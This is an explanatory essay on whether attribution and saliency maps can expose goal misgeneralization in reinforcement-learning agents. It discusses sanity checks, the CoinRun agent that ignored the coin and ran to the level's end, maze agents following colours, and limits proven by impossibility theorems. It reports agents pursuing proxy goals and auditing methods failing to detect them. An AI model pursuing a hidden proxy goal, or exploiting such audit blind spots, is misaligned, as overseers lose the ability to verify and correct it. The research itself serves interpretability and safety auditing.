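The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so it does not show how often guided backpropagation gets this right. It does show that the method's maps depend on the weights for at least one task. The experiment with digits and shapes is also closer to an auditor's problem than the original test, because it compares two competent networks that use different parts of the same picture. If one mouse followed the cheese and another followed a visible marker in the corner, their maps might differ in the same way. The experiment is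 less informative about a mouse that has learned to move in a particular direction.

### Does a bigger change mean a better map?

After the 2018 paper, some researchers used the size of the change to rank methods or to discard them. Binder and colleagues found that this ranking conflicts with the results of another test. They took the 30 regions of a photograph that a map scored highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, but it did worse than all three in the randomization test.

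Noise is part of the reason. The formula for SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of matching patches in maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A "map" of random numbers would therefore get an excellent score for changing with the weights, despite having nothing to do with the model. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from its speckle.

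Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a correct map leaves the lake blank in both cases. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential under random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size and makes a positive contribution, the less active group outweighs it only about 3% of the time.

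Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. An accurate map should therefore also stay partly the same, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less accurate.

Binder and colleagues accept the basic requirement that a map should respond to the model's weights. They argue that the test can only show whether a method passes or fails and cannot rank the methods that pass. They also concede that their blurring test uses implausible images and is an imperfect standard.

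Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One revision averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods then lost some of their advantage, but the largest SSIM difference between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

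The other revision drops similarity altogether. It randomizes the whole network at once and computes

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization, and ξ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is higher the more evenly they spread over a set of bins. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. The idea is that a random network should produce a less orderly map. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 results.

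The revised tests are not very reliable either. Hedström and colleagues scored all three versions on whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In some settings, the entropy test ranked random maps slightly above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights did. Hedström and colleagues therefore count all the methods, including guided backpropagation, as passing the yes-or-no test, so that test gives an auditor little help in choosing among them.

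### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the weight test, and the verdict often depends on how many layers they randomize and how they measure similarity. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a network that detects crop diseases, reports rank correlations between the original and randomized maps of 40 images from four apple classes:

| Layers randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
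| Classifier (top layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Plus the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Plus blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Plus blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Plus blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad would fail a test that randomized only the top two stages, but it might pass if judged only by the bottom row. *FedXCrop* treats the result as a partial failure, because low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. A map can therefore highlight the right place partly because the spots stand out in the photograph, which is weak evidence that the classifier uses them.

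*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a vision transformer for medical images, shows how much the similarity measure matters. The network produces its own attribution map, and after full randomization the map's cosine similarity with the original was still 0.963. The overlap between the top 10% of patches, however, was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but the most important patch is different in each.

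Some researchers have changed their practice in response to the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues identified, and reports rank correlation and HOG at full randomization. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM but uses the randomization test only as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the Earth's weather and climate, adds a control by also correlating the trained and randomized models' maps with the input. If both maps resemble the input, the method may be copying it.

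Some studies use weaker versions of the test. *LAYER* (2025), a medical imaging study of low back pain, randomized the whole model and treated a significant drop in the average size of the scores as confirmation that the maps depend on learned weights. But halving every weight in a linear model halves every score without changing the map's pattern. An auditor who wants to know which parts of the input a model relies on needs evidence that randomization changes the pattern.

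### Atari agents and object detectors

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the cascading test to agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They used 1,000 frames from each game to compare five methods that alter parts of a frame and measure the effect on the agent's outputs. Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient-based methods in the 2018 tests.

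The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues were an exception, because they depended little on the weights of the output layer. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The original formula combines the changes in the scores of all actions. Counting only the change for the action the agent had chosen made the maps much more sensitive to the output layer.

This matters for finding a wrong goal because the goals may differ in the output layer. Suppose the lower layers of a mouse's network detect both the cheese and the corner, and the output layer computes the score for "right" as a × corner + b × cheese. A mouse with a = 1 and b = 0 heads for the corner, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 heads for the cheese. A map that barely depends on a and b could look much the same for both mice.

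LIME, another of the five methods, appeared to fail on HOG but did well on SSIM and rank correlation. It divides the frame into segments and gives each segment a single score. The borders between segments stay the same when the weights are randomized, and HOG picks up those borders. The high HOG score is therefore probably due more to the segments than to any insensitivity to the weights.

Maps that passed the test could still be inaccurate. Huber and colleagues also started from a frame of random noise and restored the real pixels in each map's order of importance, measuring how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps did slightly better than all five methods. Two of the methods beat the random maps only after the researchers changed what replaced the removed pixels.

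An agent trained with reinforcement learning has no labels to shuffle, so the study covers only the weight test. The nearest equivalent of the label test would be to train a second agent with a different reward and compare the two agents' maps on the same frames.

Tests on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, add evidence that the architecture matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the randomized map still looked like the output of an edge detector. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1.

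Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN it produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted under random weights and kept the SSIM high. A result for one network is therefore a poor guide to another, and an auditor would have to run the test on the agent in question. The paper is also loose about what counts as a pass, since every method passes on every detector in the results section, but the conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass both tests.

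### What an auditor can infer

If a map stays the same when the auditor randomizes the whole network, it is not evidence about the agent's goal, because it would look the same whether the mouse had learned to seek cheese, to seek the corner or nothing at all. The highlighted region may still happen to be the one the agent uses, just as an edge detector may happen to outline the right object. A high similarity score after randomizing only the top layers is weaker grounds for rejecting a method, for the reasons Binder and colleagues give.

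Passing both tests shows that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, but little else. A method that ignored the image and colored pixels at random, using the weights as the random seed, would pass with nearly ideal scores because any change in the weights would completely change its maps. Yet those maps would reveal nothing about what the agent looks at. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says the same of the weight test.

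The tests also compare a trained network with one that has lost its abilities, which is easier than the distinction an auditor has to make. An agent with a misgeneralized goal is competent, and its network may have most of the same features as a sound agent's. To find out whether a map highlights the right cue, an experimenter needs a model whose reasoning is already known. The review describes a procedure that uses one, the white box check, which applies the attribution method to a transparent model as if it were opaque and compares the explanation with how the model works.

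## What did attribution show about the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin?

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids pits and enemies, and finishes by touching a coin. Software generates each level at random, but in ordinary levels the coin is always at the far right. An agent can therefore earn full reward by learning either to reach the coin or to run right. CoinRun has been the most direct test of whether attribution exposes a wrong goal. In 2020, interpretability researchers published detailed attribution maps of a CoinRun agent. A year later, another group moved the coin and found that the same agent ran past it.

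### A feature that detected coins

The 2020 agent sees one frame at a time, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and has no memory of earlier frames. Its network has five convolutional layers, followed by dense layers and ten outputs: a value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The team trained it for about two billion time steps, until it failed about one level in 200. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the value estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per time step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 50 steps, the value is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95.

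The team attributed the value estimate to the third convolutional layer rather than to the pixels, because that was where they found features that responded to whole objects. They used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero activation. This method takes the difference between the value estimate and its value at the baseline, and divides it among the positions in the frame and the layer's 32 channels, each of which detects a different pattern.

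Thirty-two heatmaps per frame are too many to read, so the team condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each row of a table as a weighted sum of a few patterns. Suppose three positions have attributions of (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) over three channels. Two patterns, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are enough to reproduce the table. The first position is twice the first pattern, the second position equals the first pattern, and the third position is three times the second pattern. The team extracted such patterns from a few thousand frames, treating positive and negative attributions separately, and labeled each pattern by looking at the patches of game image that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins.

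The coin feature usually had positive attribution, meaning a coin in view raised the value estimate, while enemies usually lowered it. The maps also explained some of the network's mistakes. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. Anyone reading these maps could reasonably have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin.

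### Checking the features by editing the network

The team did not rely on the maps alone. To test whether the features did what their labels suggested, they edited the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. If v is the feature's pattern over the channels and a is the activation at some position, the edited network works with

a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

which is what remains of a after subtracting the part that points along v. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

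| Version of the agent | Killed by a buzzsaw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other abilities intact, so the feature's label was right. When the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws killed it in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature caused only about 39% as many extra deaths, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

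Both edits removed hazards but left the coin. Applying the same edit to the coin feature would have been informative even on ordinary levels. An agent that steered by the coin should have failed more often without it, while one that simply ran right should have done about as well as before. If performance hadn't changed, that would have been a weak warning that the agent ignored the coin, since the network might have had a second way of detecting coins.

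The 2020 team wanted to know what the agent had learned and why it sometimes failed on ordinary levels. They were not looking for a wrong goal, though they did point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could divide the credit between them in several ways. The maps missed a signal, but the team had made no prediction about levels with the coin elsewhere.

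Attribution did reveal a different defect. The team also trained agents on fewer levels, and those trained on 100 finished only 62% to 64% of new levels, compared with 99% for agents trained on 100,000. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features to be interpretable in the 100-level agents and 84% in the 100,000-level agents. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, as one would expect if it had memorized the levels. The team call these ratings illustrative, because the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at. Still, the agents with fewer interpretable features did worse on new levels, which is a capability failure. An agent with a misgeneralized goal plays well, and the features of the agent that would run past the coin were easy to interpret.

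### The same agent with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper first appeared in 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues). For that version, the researchers trained their own agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then tested them on new levels with the coin in random but reachable places. The agents avoided the obstacles, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To rule out a quirk of their own training, the researchers also tested the published 2020 agent on the modified levels. It behaved the same way, picking up the coin only when it happened to run into it.

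A running agent often hits the coin by chance because the coin is in its path. In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a standard agent trained on ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline that picked at random between running right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. The agent's score has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. In one level they show, the agent jumps endlessly against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

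An invisible coin makes a better baseline because the agent keeps all its skills and just can't see the coin. Shah and colleagues tried this with agents that had memory and were trained with a different algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues used the same baseline, and their agents ran past a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so some agents may be weakly attracted to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own scores differ considerably from the 2022 figures because the two papers used different baselines.

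The rate of accidental coin collection can mislead an auditor. An agent that collects the coin in 59% of unfamiliar levels, and whose attribution maps show a coin feature with positive value, appears to seek the coin and sometimes fail. Comparison with the baseline shows that the agent collects almost all of those coins by accident.

### What the maps showed afterwards

After learning that the agent ignored the coin, the researchers applied the 2020 team's tools to the modified levels. The coin now generally received no positive attribution. There was also no longer a clean coin feature. Several features responded to coins, but some mixed them with buzzsaws and others with colored ground. The researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on the coin's surroundings, but they could not tell exactly how.

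A member of the 2020 team replied with several reasons for caution:

- CoinRun exists in two versions. The 2020 agent had trained on the original, in which two gray squares at the top left of the frame show its speed. The levels with the moved coin came from a later version without the squares, so the agent faced two changes at once, and either could have disturbed the maps.

- The researchers had used the modified levels both to pick out the main features and to compute their attributions. The old coin feature might still have had some positive value there, but too little for the factorization to select it. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the modified ones would have settled this.

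- A fall in the coin's attribution can have two causes. The lower layers may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the upper layers may give the same response less weight. The reply suggested that both were probably involved.

- The image patches used to label a feature are the ones that activate it most. A feature that gives coins only a small weight may therefore still appear to be about coins.

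The reply accepted the behavior and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but disputed how to read the maps. The third point matters most for exposing a wrong goal, because the heatmap looks the same under two causes that call for different conclusions. If the lower layers fail to recognize a coin away from the wall, the agent may be following something like "a coin next to a wall". If they recognize it and the upper layers disregard it, the coin does not drive the estimate.

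The 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' paper adds another kind of map, made from the plain gradient of the value estimate with respect to the pixels. In both training and test levels, the end wall received large attributions, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The sign of the attributions was hard to interpret because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value, so the researchers used only the absolute size. They concluded that the maps alone could establish only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

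The maps support even this modest claim less firmly than they seem to, because the researchers divided each map by its own largest value before displaying it. Intensities can therefore be safely compared only within a frame. For example, a coin with a slope of 0.02 in a frame where nothing else matters would look as intense as a wall with a slope of 2 in another frame.

The bright wall in the training levels is not a reliable warning, because a sound agent might well produce the same map. In training, the end wall always stood beside the coin, so seeing the wall was good evidence that reward was near, and an accurate value function should respond to it whether the agent was after the coin or the wall. An auditor could have seen the bright wall without moving anything, but it doesn't supply the warning that the 2020 maps lacked. The maps gave a clearer indication only after somebody had moved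 the coin, and that person could simply watch where the agent went.

### Changing the scene instead

The tests that separated the coin from the wall used interventions. An informal early test in 2021 plotted the agent's value estimate over a single run in a modified level. The estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall. For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates on 950 images with and without the coin and found that the value function's proxy was the end wall.

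The agent's proxy goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was trying to reach the wall by making the wall permeable. A policy that aimed for the wall should have stopped there, or at least lost its way after passing through. The agent passed through and kept going in all 114 cases. If the cases are independent, the true rate is above 97% with 95% confidence.

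The agent's policy and value function had therefore learned different proxies. They share convolutional layers but have separate outputs, and the agent does not use its value estimate when it picks an action, so nothing in a finished agent forces the two to agree.

This complicates the use of attribution more than the blurred maps do. Suppose a perfect method had shown that the value estimate depended only on the end wall. An auditor would have understood the value estimate correctly but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A map of the policy would have been the right one to consult, but an agent that simply moves right may need to look only at the obstacles in its way. An accurate policy map might then mark only pits, platforms and enemies, which a coin-seeking agent would also need to watch.

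### Does the network represent the coin at all?

The 2020 maps suggest that the network detected coins, but a later experiment suggests that some CoinRun agents hardly represent them, at least in the layer that feeds their decisions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ordinary levels and tested it on levels with the coin moved. An expert agent took over for a step whenever the first agent's action probabilities showed that it was unsure. The expert rarely took over when the agent met the misplaced coin. It took over most often when the agent reached the far right wall, where the coin would normally have been, and by then the agent had usually made its mistake.

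The researchers then trained controllers to choose, at each step, between the agent's action and the expert's. They trained them on the modified levels so that the controllers could learn that the coin mattered. The controller given the raw game frame called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. The controller given only the activations of the agent's next-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second controller had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin.

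That goes slightly beyond the evidence. A controller that does well by detecting ledges gains little from picking up a faint trace of the coin, so its failure to use the coin does not prove that no trace was there. The result is also compatible with the 2020 maps, because the coin feature was in the third convolutional layer, early in the network, and later layers can discard what earlier ones detect. Some trace must have reached the end of the 2020 agent's network, since the coin changed the value estimate, but that was a different network trained on the other version of the game.

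Both results fit an agent that detects the coin but does not seek it. If so, an auditor who finds a coin detector inside a network learns very little about whether the agent will go to the coin. The detector's effect on the value estimate is better evidence, but in this case it was still not enough to predict the agent's behavior.

### A few misplaced coins in training

The wrong goal was easy to prevent if developers anticipated it. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, then tested them with the coin placed randomly in every level. At 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 training levels, agents ran past the coin roughly a third as often as those trained only on ordinary levels. Agents also died or got stuck more often as the share rose. This may be because a few unusual levels are enough to teach an agent that running right doesn't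 always work, but too few to make it good at reaching the coin elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues varied the distance instead of the frequency. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned that the coin was the target and went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

CoinRun seems to be a relatively easy case, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied agents that needed a much larger share of such levels. The researchers assume that the developer can train on these levels once somebody has identified them, and that the reward in them is reliable. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the need for new rewards with a method called ACE, and the resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of the modified levels.

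None of these remedies depends on an attribution map. They require the idea that the coin might not always be at the end of the level, and a map could have prompted that idea. A heatmap in which the wall is as bright as the coin is a reason to test the agent on a level where the two are in different places, even if it cannot predict what the agent will do there.

### Keys, colors and the limits of a heatmap

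Some agents in the other games made errors that a map could show more easily. Koch and colleagues report that in the game with keys and chests, where collected keys appear as icons in the top right corner of the frame, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach those icons instead of opening the remaining chests. A policy map might well reveal this error, because the icons have a fixed position and an agent pursuing the intended goal has no reason to move toward them.

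Attribution also looks promising for the maze agent trained to reach a yellow line. In Langosco and colleagues' 102 tests, the agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to have learned the color rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) first noticed that shrinking the frame to the agent's resolution made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore often have gone for the gem because it could not see the line. They redrew both objects in pure colors, built a smaller maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. They also measured how often an agent steps on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so a rate of 80% already counts as a full preference in their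 maze.

Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line by using only one of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that training settles on a channel more or less arbitrarily, and that the agent's apparent preference for colors or shapes follows largely from that choice. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so other factors also played a part. The random seed that sets the initial weights and the training levels could change which object an agent preferred. Of 512 agents trained identically except for the seed, only one was both highly capable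 and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although its goal in training had been a white line.

An audit of one agent may therefore not apply to the next, even if the developer changes only the seed. The usual ways of drawing a heatmap can also hide the difference between agents. For example, at a pixel of the yellow line, one agent might have slopes of 0.9 for red, 0 for green and 0 for blue, while another has 0, 0.9 and 0. Averaging over the colors, as in the CoinRun gradient maps, gives 0.3 for both agents, and taking the largest slope gives 0.9 for both. The two maps are identical and correctly mark the line, but the agents will go to different lines if the maze contains a red one and a green one.

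## Why can an accurate map leave the agent's goal undecided?

A better display would distinguish between the two agents that go to yellow lines, but other ambiguities remain even if a method computes every score without error and displays them all. When two cues always appear together in training, many value functions fit the training levels equally well, and some of them also produce the same attribution map.

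### How a network can split the credit

The 2020 CoinRun team ran into this when their buzzsaw feature had positive attribution in one spot and negative attribution right next to it. Their best guess was that the cause lay in cues that rise and fall together. In their toy example, the value estimate ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Any amounts a for the coin and b for the wall fit the training levels if

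a + b = 2

A coin away from the wall is then worth a, which could be 3, 1, 0 or −1.

When the two effects add, an accurate map settles the question. Integrated gradients gives a to the coin and b to the wall, so the auditor can read off what the coin is worth alone. But someone who sees a negative score on the wall might wrongly conclude that the agent avoids walls, when the network is only correcting an overestimate from the coin.

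*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related trap. Many popular methods, including integrated gradients, give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose a coin detector also responds to glare, so that its reading is coin + glare. The network can measure the glare in an empty patch of sky and subtract it:

(coin + glare) − glare = coin

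An accurate map highlights the sky because the network uses it, even though the agent's only goal is the coin. An auditor who mistook the sky for a proxy goal would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal had misgeneralized.

### Three value functions of a coin and a wall

The ambiguity is harder to resolve when the effects of the cues aren't additive. Let c be 1 if the coin is visible and 0 if not, and define w the same way for the wall. The table compares three value functions, which were constructed for illustration and not measured from any agent.

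| Value function | Coin alone | Wall alone | Both | Integrated gradients, both present | Fall when one cue is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = c + w | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 to each | 1 |
| V = 2cw | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 to each | 2 |
| V = max(c, w) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Depends on the wiring | 0 |

For V = c + w, the slope with respect to the coin is 1 along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the coin gets an attribution of 1. For V = 2cw, the slope is 2w. Since w rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, the average slope is 1, and the coin again gets 1. The wall gets 1 in both cases by the same argument. The two maps are identical and accurate, but a coin away from the wall is worth 1 under V = c + w and nothing under V = 2cw.

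Shapley values give the same scores. They average each cue's contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. Under V = 2cw, the coin contributes 0 if it is added before the wall and 2 if it is added after, so its score is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features or the network's logic. When cues interact, even the correct way to divide credit is unclear. In their example, the function is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole increase of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values credit 1/2 to each input. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". A map can therefore be accurate only by its own method's definition of credit.

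Occlusion separates V = c + w from V = 2cw, but its map for V = max(c, w) is blank because either cue alone is enough. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, warn that occlusion can underestimate the importance of cues in such cases. The blank map correctly implies that the value stays at 1 when the wall disappears and the coin remains, but a score of zero doesn't show that the agent doesn't care about a cue.

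Integrated gradients has a different problem with V = max(c, w). The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the line c = w, where the function has a kink and so no gradient. A network could compute the function as w + ReLU(c − w) or as c + ReLU(w − c). Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the wall in the first version and to the coin in the second.

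### Goals with no place in the image

Some preferences get no attribution at all. Suppose an agent moves right whenever its score for "right" exceeds its score for "left", and the difference is

D = 3 − 2h

where h is 1 if there is a hazard just ahead and 0 if not. D is always positive, so the agent always moves right. This is another constructed case, but it resembles the habit that Langosco and colleagues observed in CoinRun.

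Completeness means that the attributions add up to D at the current frame minus D at the baseline. If the baseline contains no hazard, the constant 3 appears in both and cancels, so the map of a frame without a hazard is blank. When a hazard is in view, the map assigns −2 to the hazard and so marks only the one consideration against moving right. Other methods that compare the input with a baseline behave the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues state that their method, DeepLIFT, never assigns importance to a network's constant terms.

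An auditor could find the constant by looking at the baseline's output, which is 3, instead of the map. That works only if the baseline is a sensible picture.

A preference for a direction can also show up as a highlight in the image. Some squares in the image show the agent's speed, and the 2020 team found that their coin feature also responded strongly to one of them when it was white, which meant that the agent was moving right at full speed. A highlight on that square would fit an agent that just keeps running right, but it would also fit an agent that wants the coin, because that agent has to know its speed to time its jumps.

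A network can also track elapsed time, even when no object represents it. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken. It argues that in such games, an agent can estimate value accurately only by memorizing how many steps remain in each level. The CoinRun agent that seemed to have memorized its 100 training levels probably did something similar, because its value estimate increased smoothly. An accurate map of that agent would mark background objects, but it would not show that the network was using them to tell how much time had passed.

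Even when the important feature has a location, a heatmap shows where it is but not which of its properties matters. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of the T-wave, a bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat. A highlight there could reflect the wave's height, shape or timing.

Proxies that are intermediate steps toward the goal are hard to detect for another reason. In the training levels of the game with keys and chests, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. An agent whose goal is to open chests should go for every key, and an accurate map would highlight keys both for this agent and for one whose goal is to collect keys. The two agents should behave differently once they hold enough keys for all the remaining chests, which can't happen in training. That difference depends on comparing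 the number of keys held with the number of chests left, and this comparison isn't a region of the image that a map could highlight.

### A value map need not describe the policy

Even a map that fully explained the value function would only explain the agent's prediction of return, and its behavior may depend on other things, as it did in CoinRun. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that this difference can arise even in an agent that works correctly. Its example is a gridworld with four squares in two rows and the goal to the north. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, but the best move is north from every square.

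If neither coordinate is known, the expected return is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces that to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. The map marks the agent's row as important, but the agent would go north whatever row it was in.

The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is always 0. Every square therefore gets a score of 0, including the two opposing marks that force the agent to block. A value map can thus highlight features that don't affect the agent's moves and miss features that do.

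A policy map is closer to behavior, but it shows what affects the agent's choice, and that may have little to do with its goal. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where the left and right turns are equally good. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. An accurate policy map highlights the sign, yet the agent would do just as well without the sign.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore distinguishes an agent's behavior, its outcomes and the agent's predictions of those outcomes, and criticizes earlier work for conflating the three. Explaining outcomes means measuring how the agent's return would change if it had to act without some piece of information. This could help with the mouse even in ordinary training mazes. If the experimenter hides the cheese, a mouse that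 seeks the corner does just as well, while one that relies on the cheese may get lost. But this tests the mouse's behavior by intervention, and a heatmap would only display the result.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that methods that are both complete and linear cannot guarantee correct answers about how a model behaves. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

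The auditor in the theorem wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value and the rest of the input stays fixed. The auditor sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible responses, such as "flat" and "rising". There are two main assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values in question. A black image usually meets this condition.
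- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine either response near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting a response, across all models whose output responds. Its specificity is its lowest probability of clearing a model, across all models whose output is flat. Flagging models at random 90% of the time gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

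For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a value of 0.8 and a baseline of 0, and the auditor asks how the output behaves when the feature is between 0.7 and 0.9. Model A's output stays at 1 over this range, while model B's rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1.5, so both equal 1 at 0.8. Below 0.7, each output can follow a straight line to any value at the baseline. If both models output 0 at the baseline, completeness gives the feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. If both output 1 there, the score is 0 in both. The score therefore doesn't show whether the output responds to small changes in the feature around 0.8.

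The proof extends to groups of features whose effects add up within the range, so asking about all of a coin's pixels together doesn't avoid the problem. It doesn't cover changes that take a feature to a single fixed baseline, such as removing the coin when the baseline is the same frame without a coin or wall, but interacting cues cause a similar problem there. With a baseline of (0, 0), V = 2w and V = c + 3w − 2cw both give the coin an attribution of 0 and the wall 2, even though the coin has no effect on the first function and a coin alone is worth 1 under the second.

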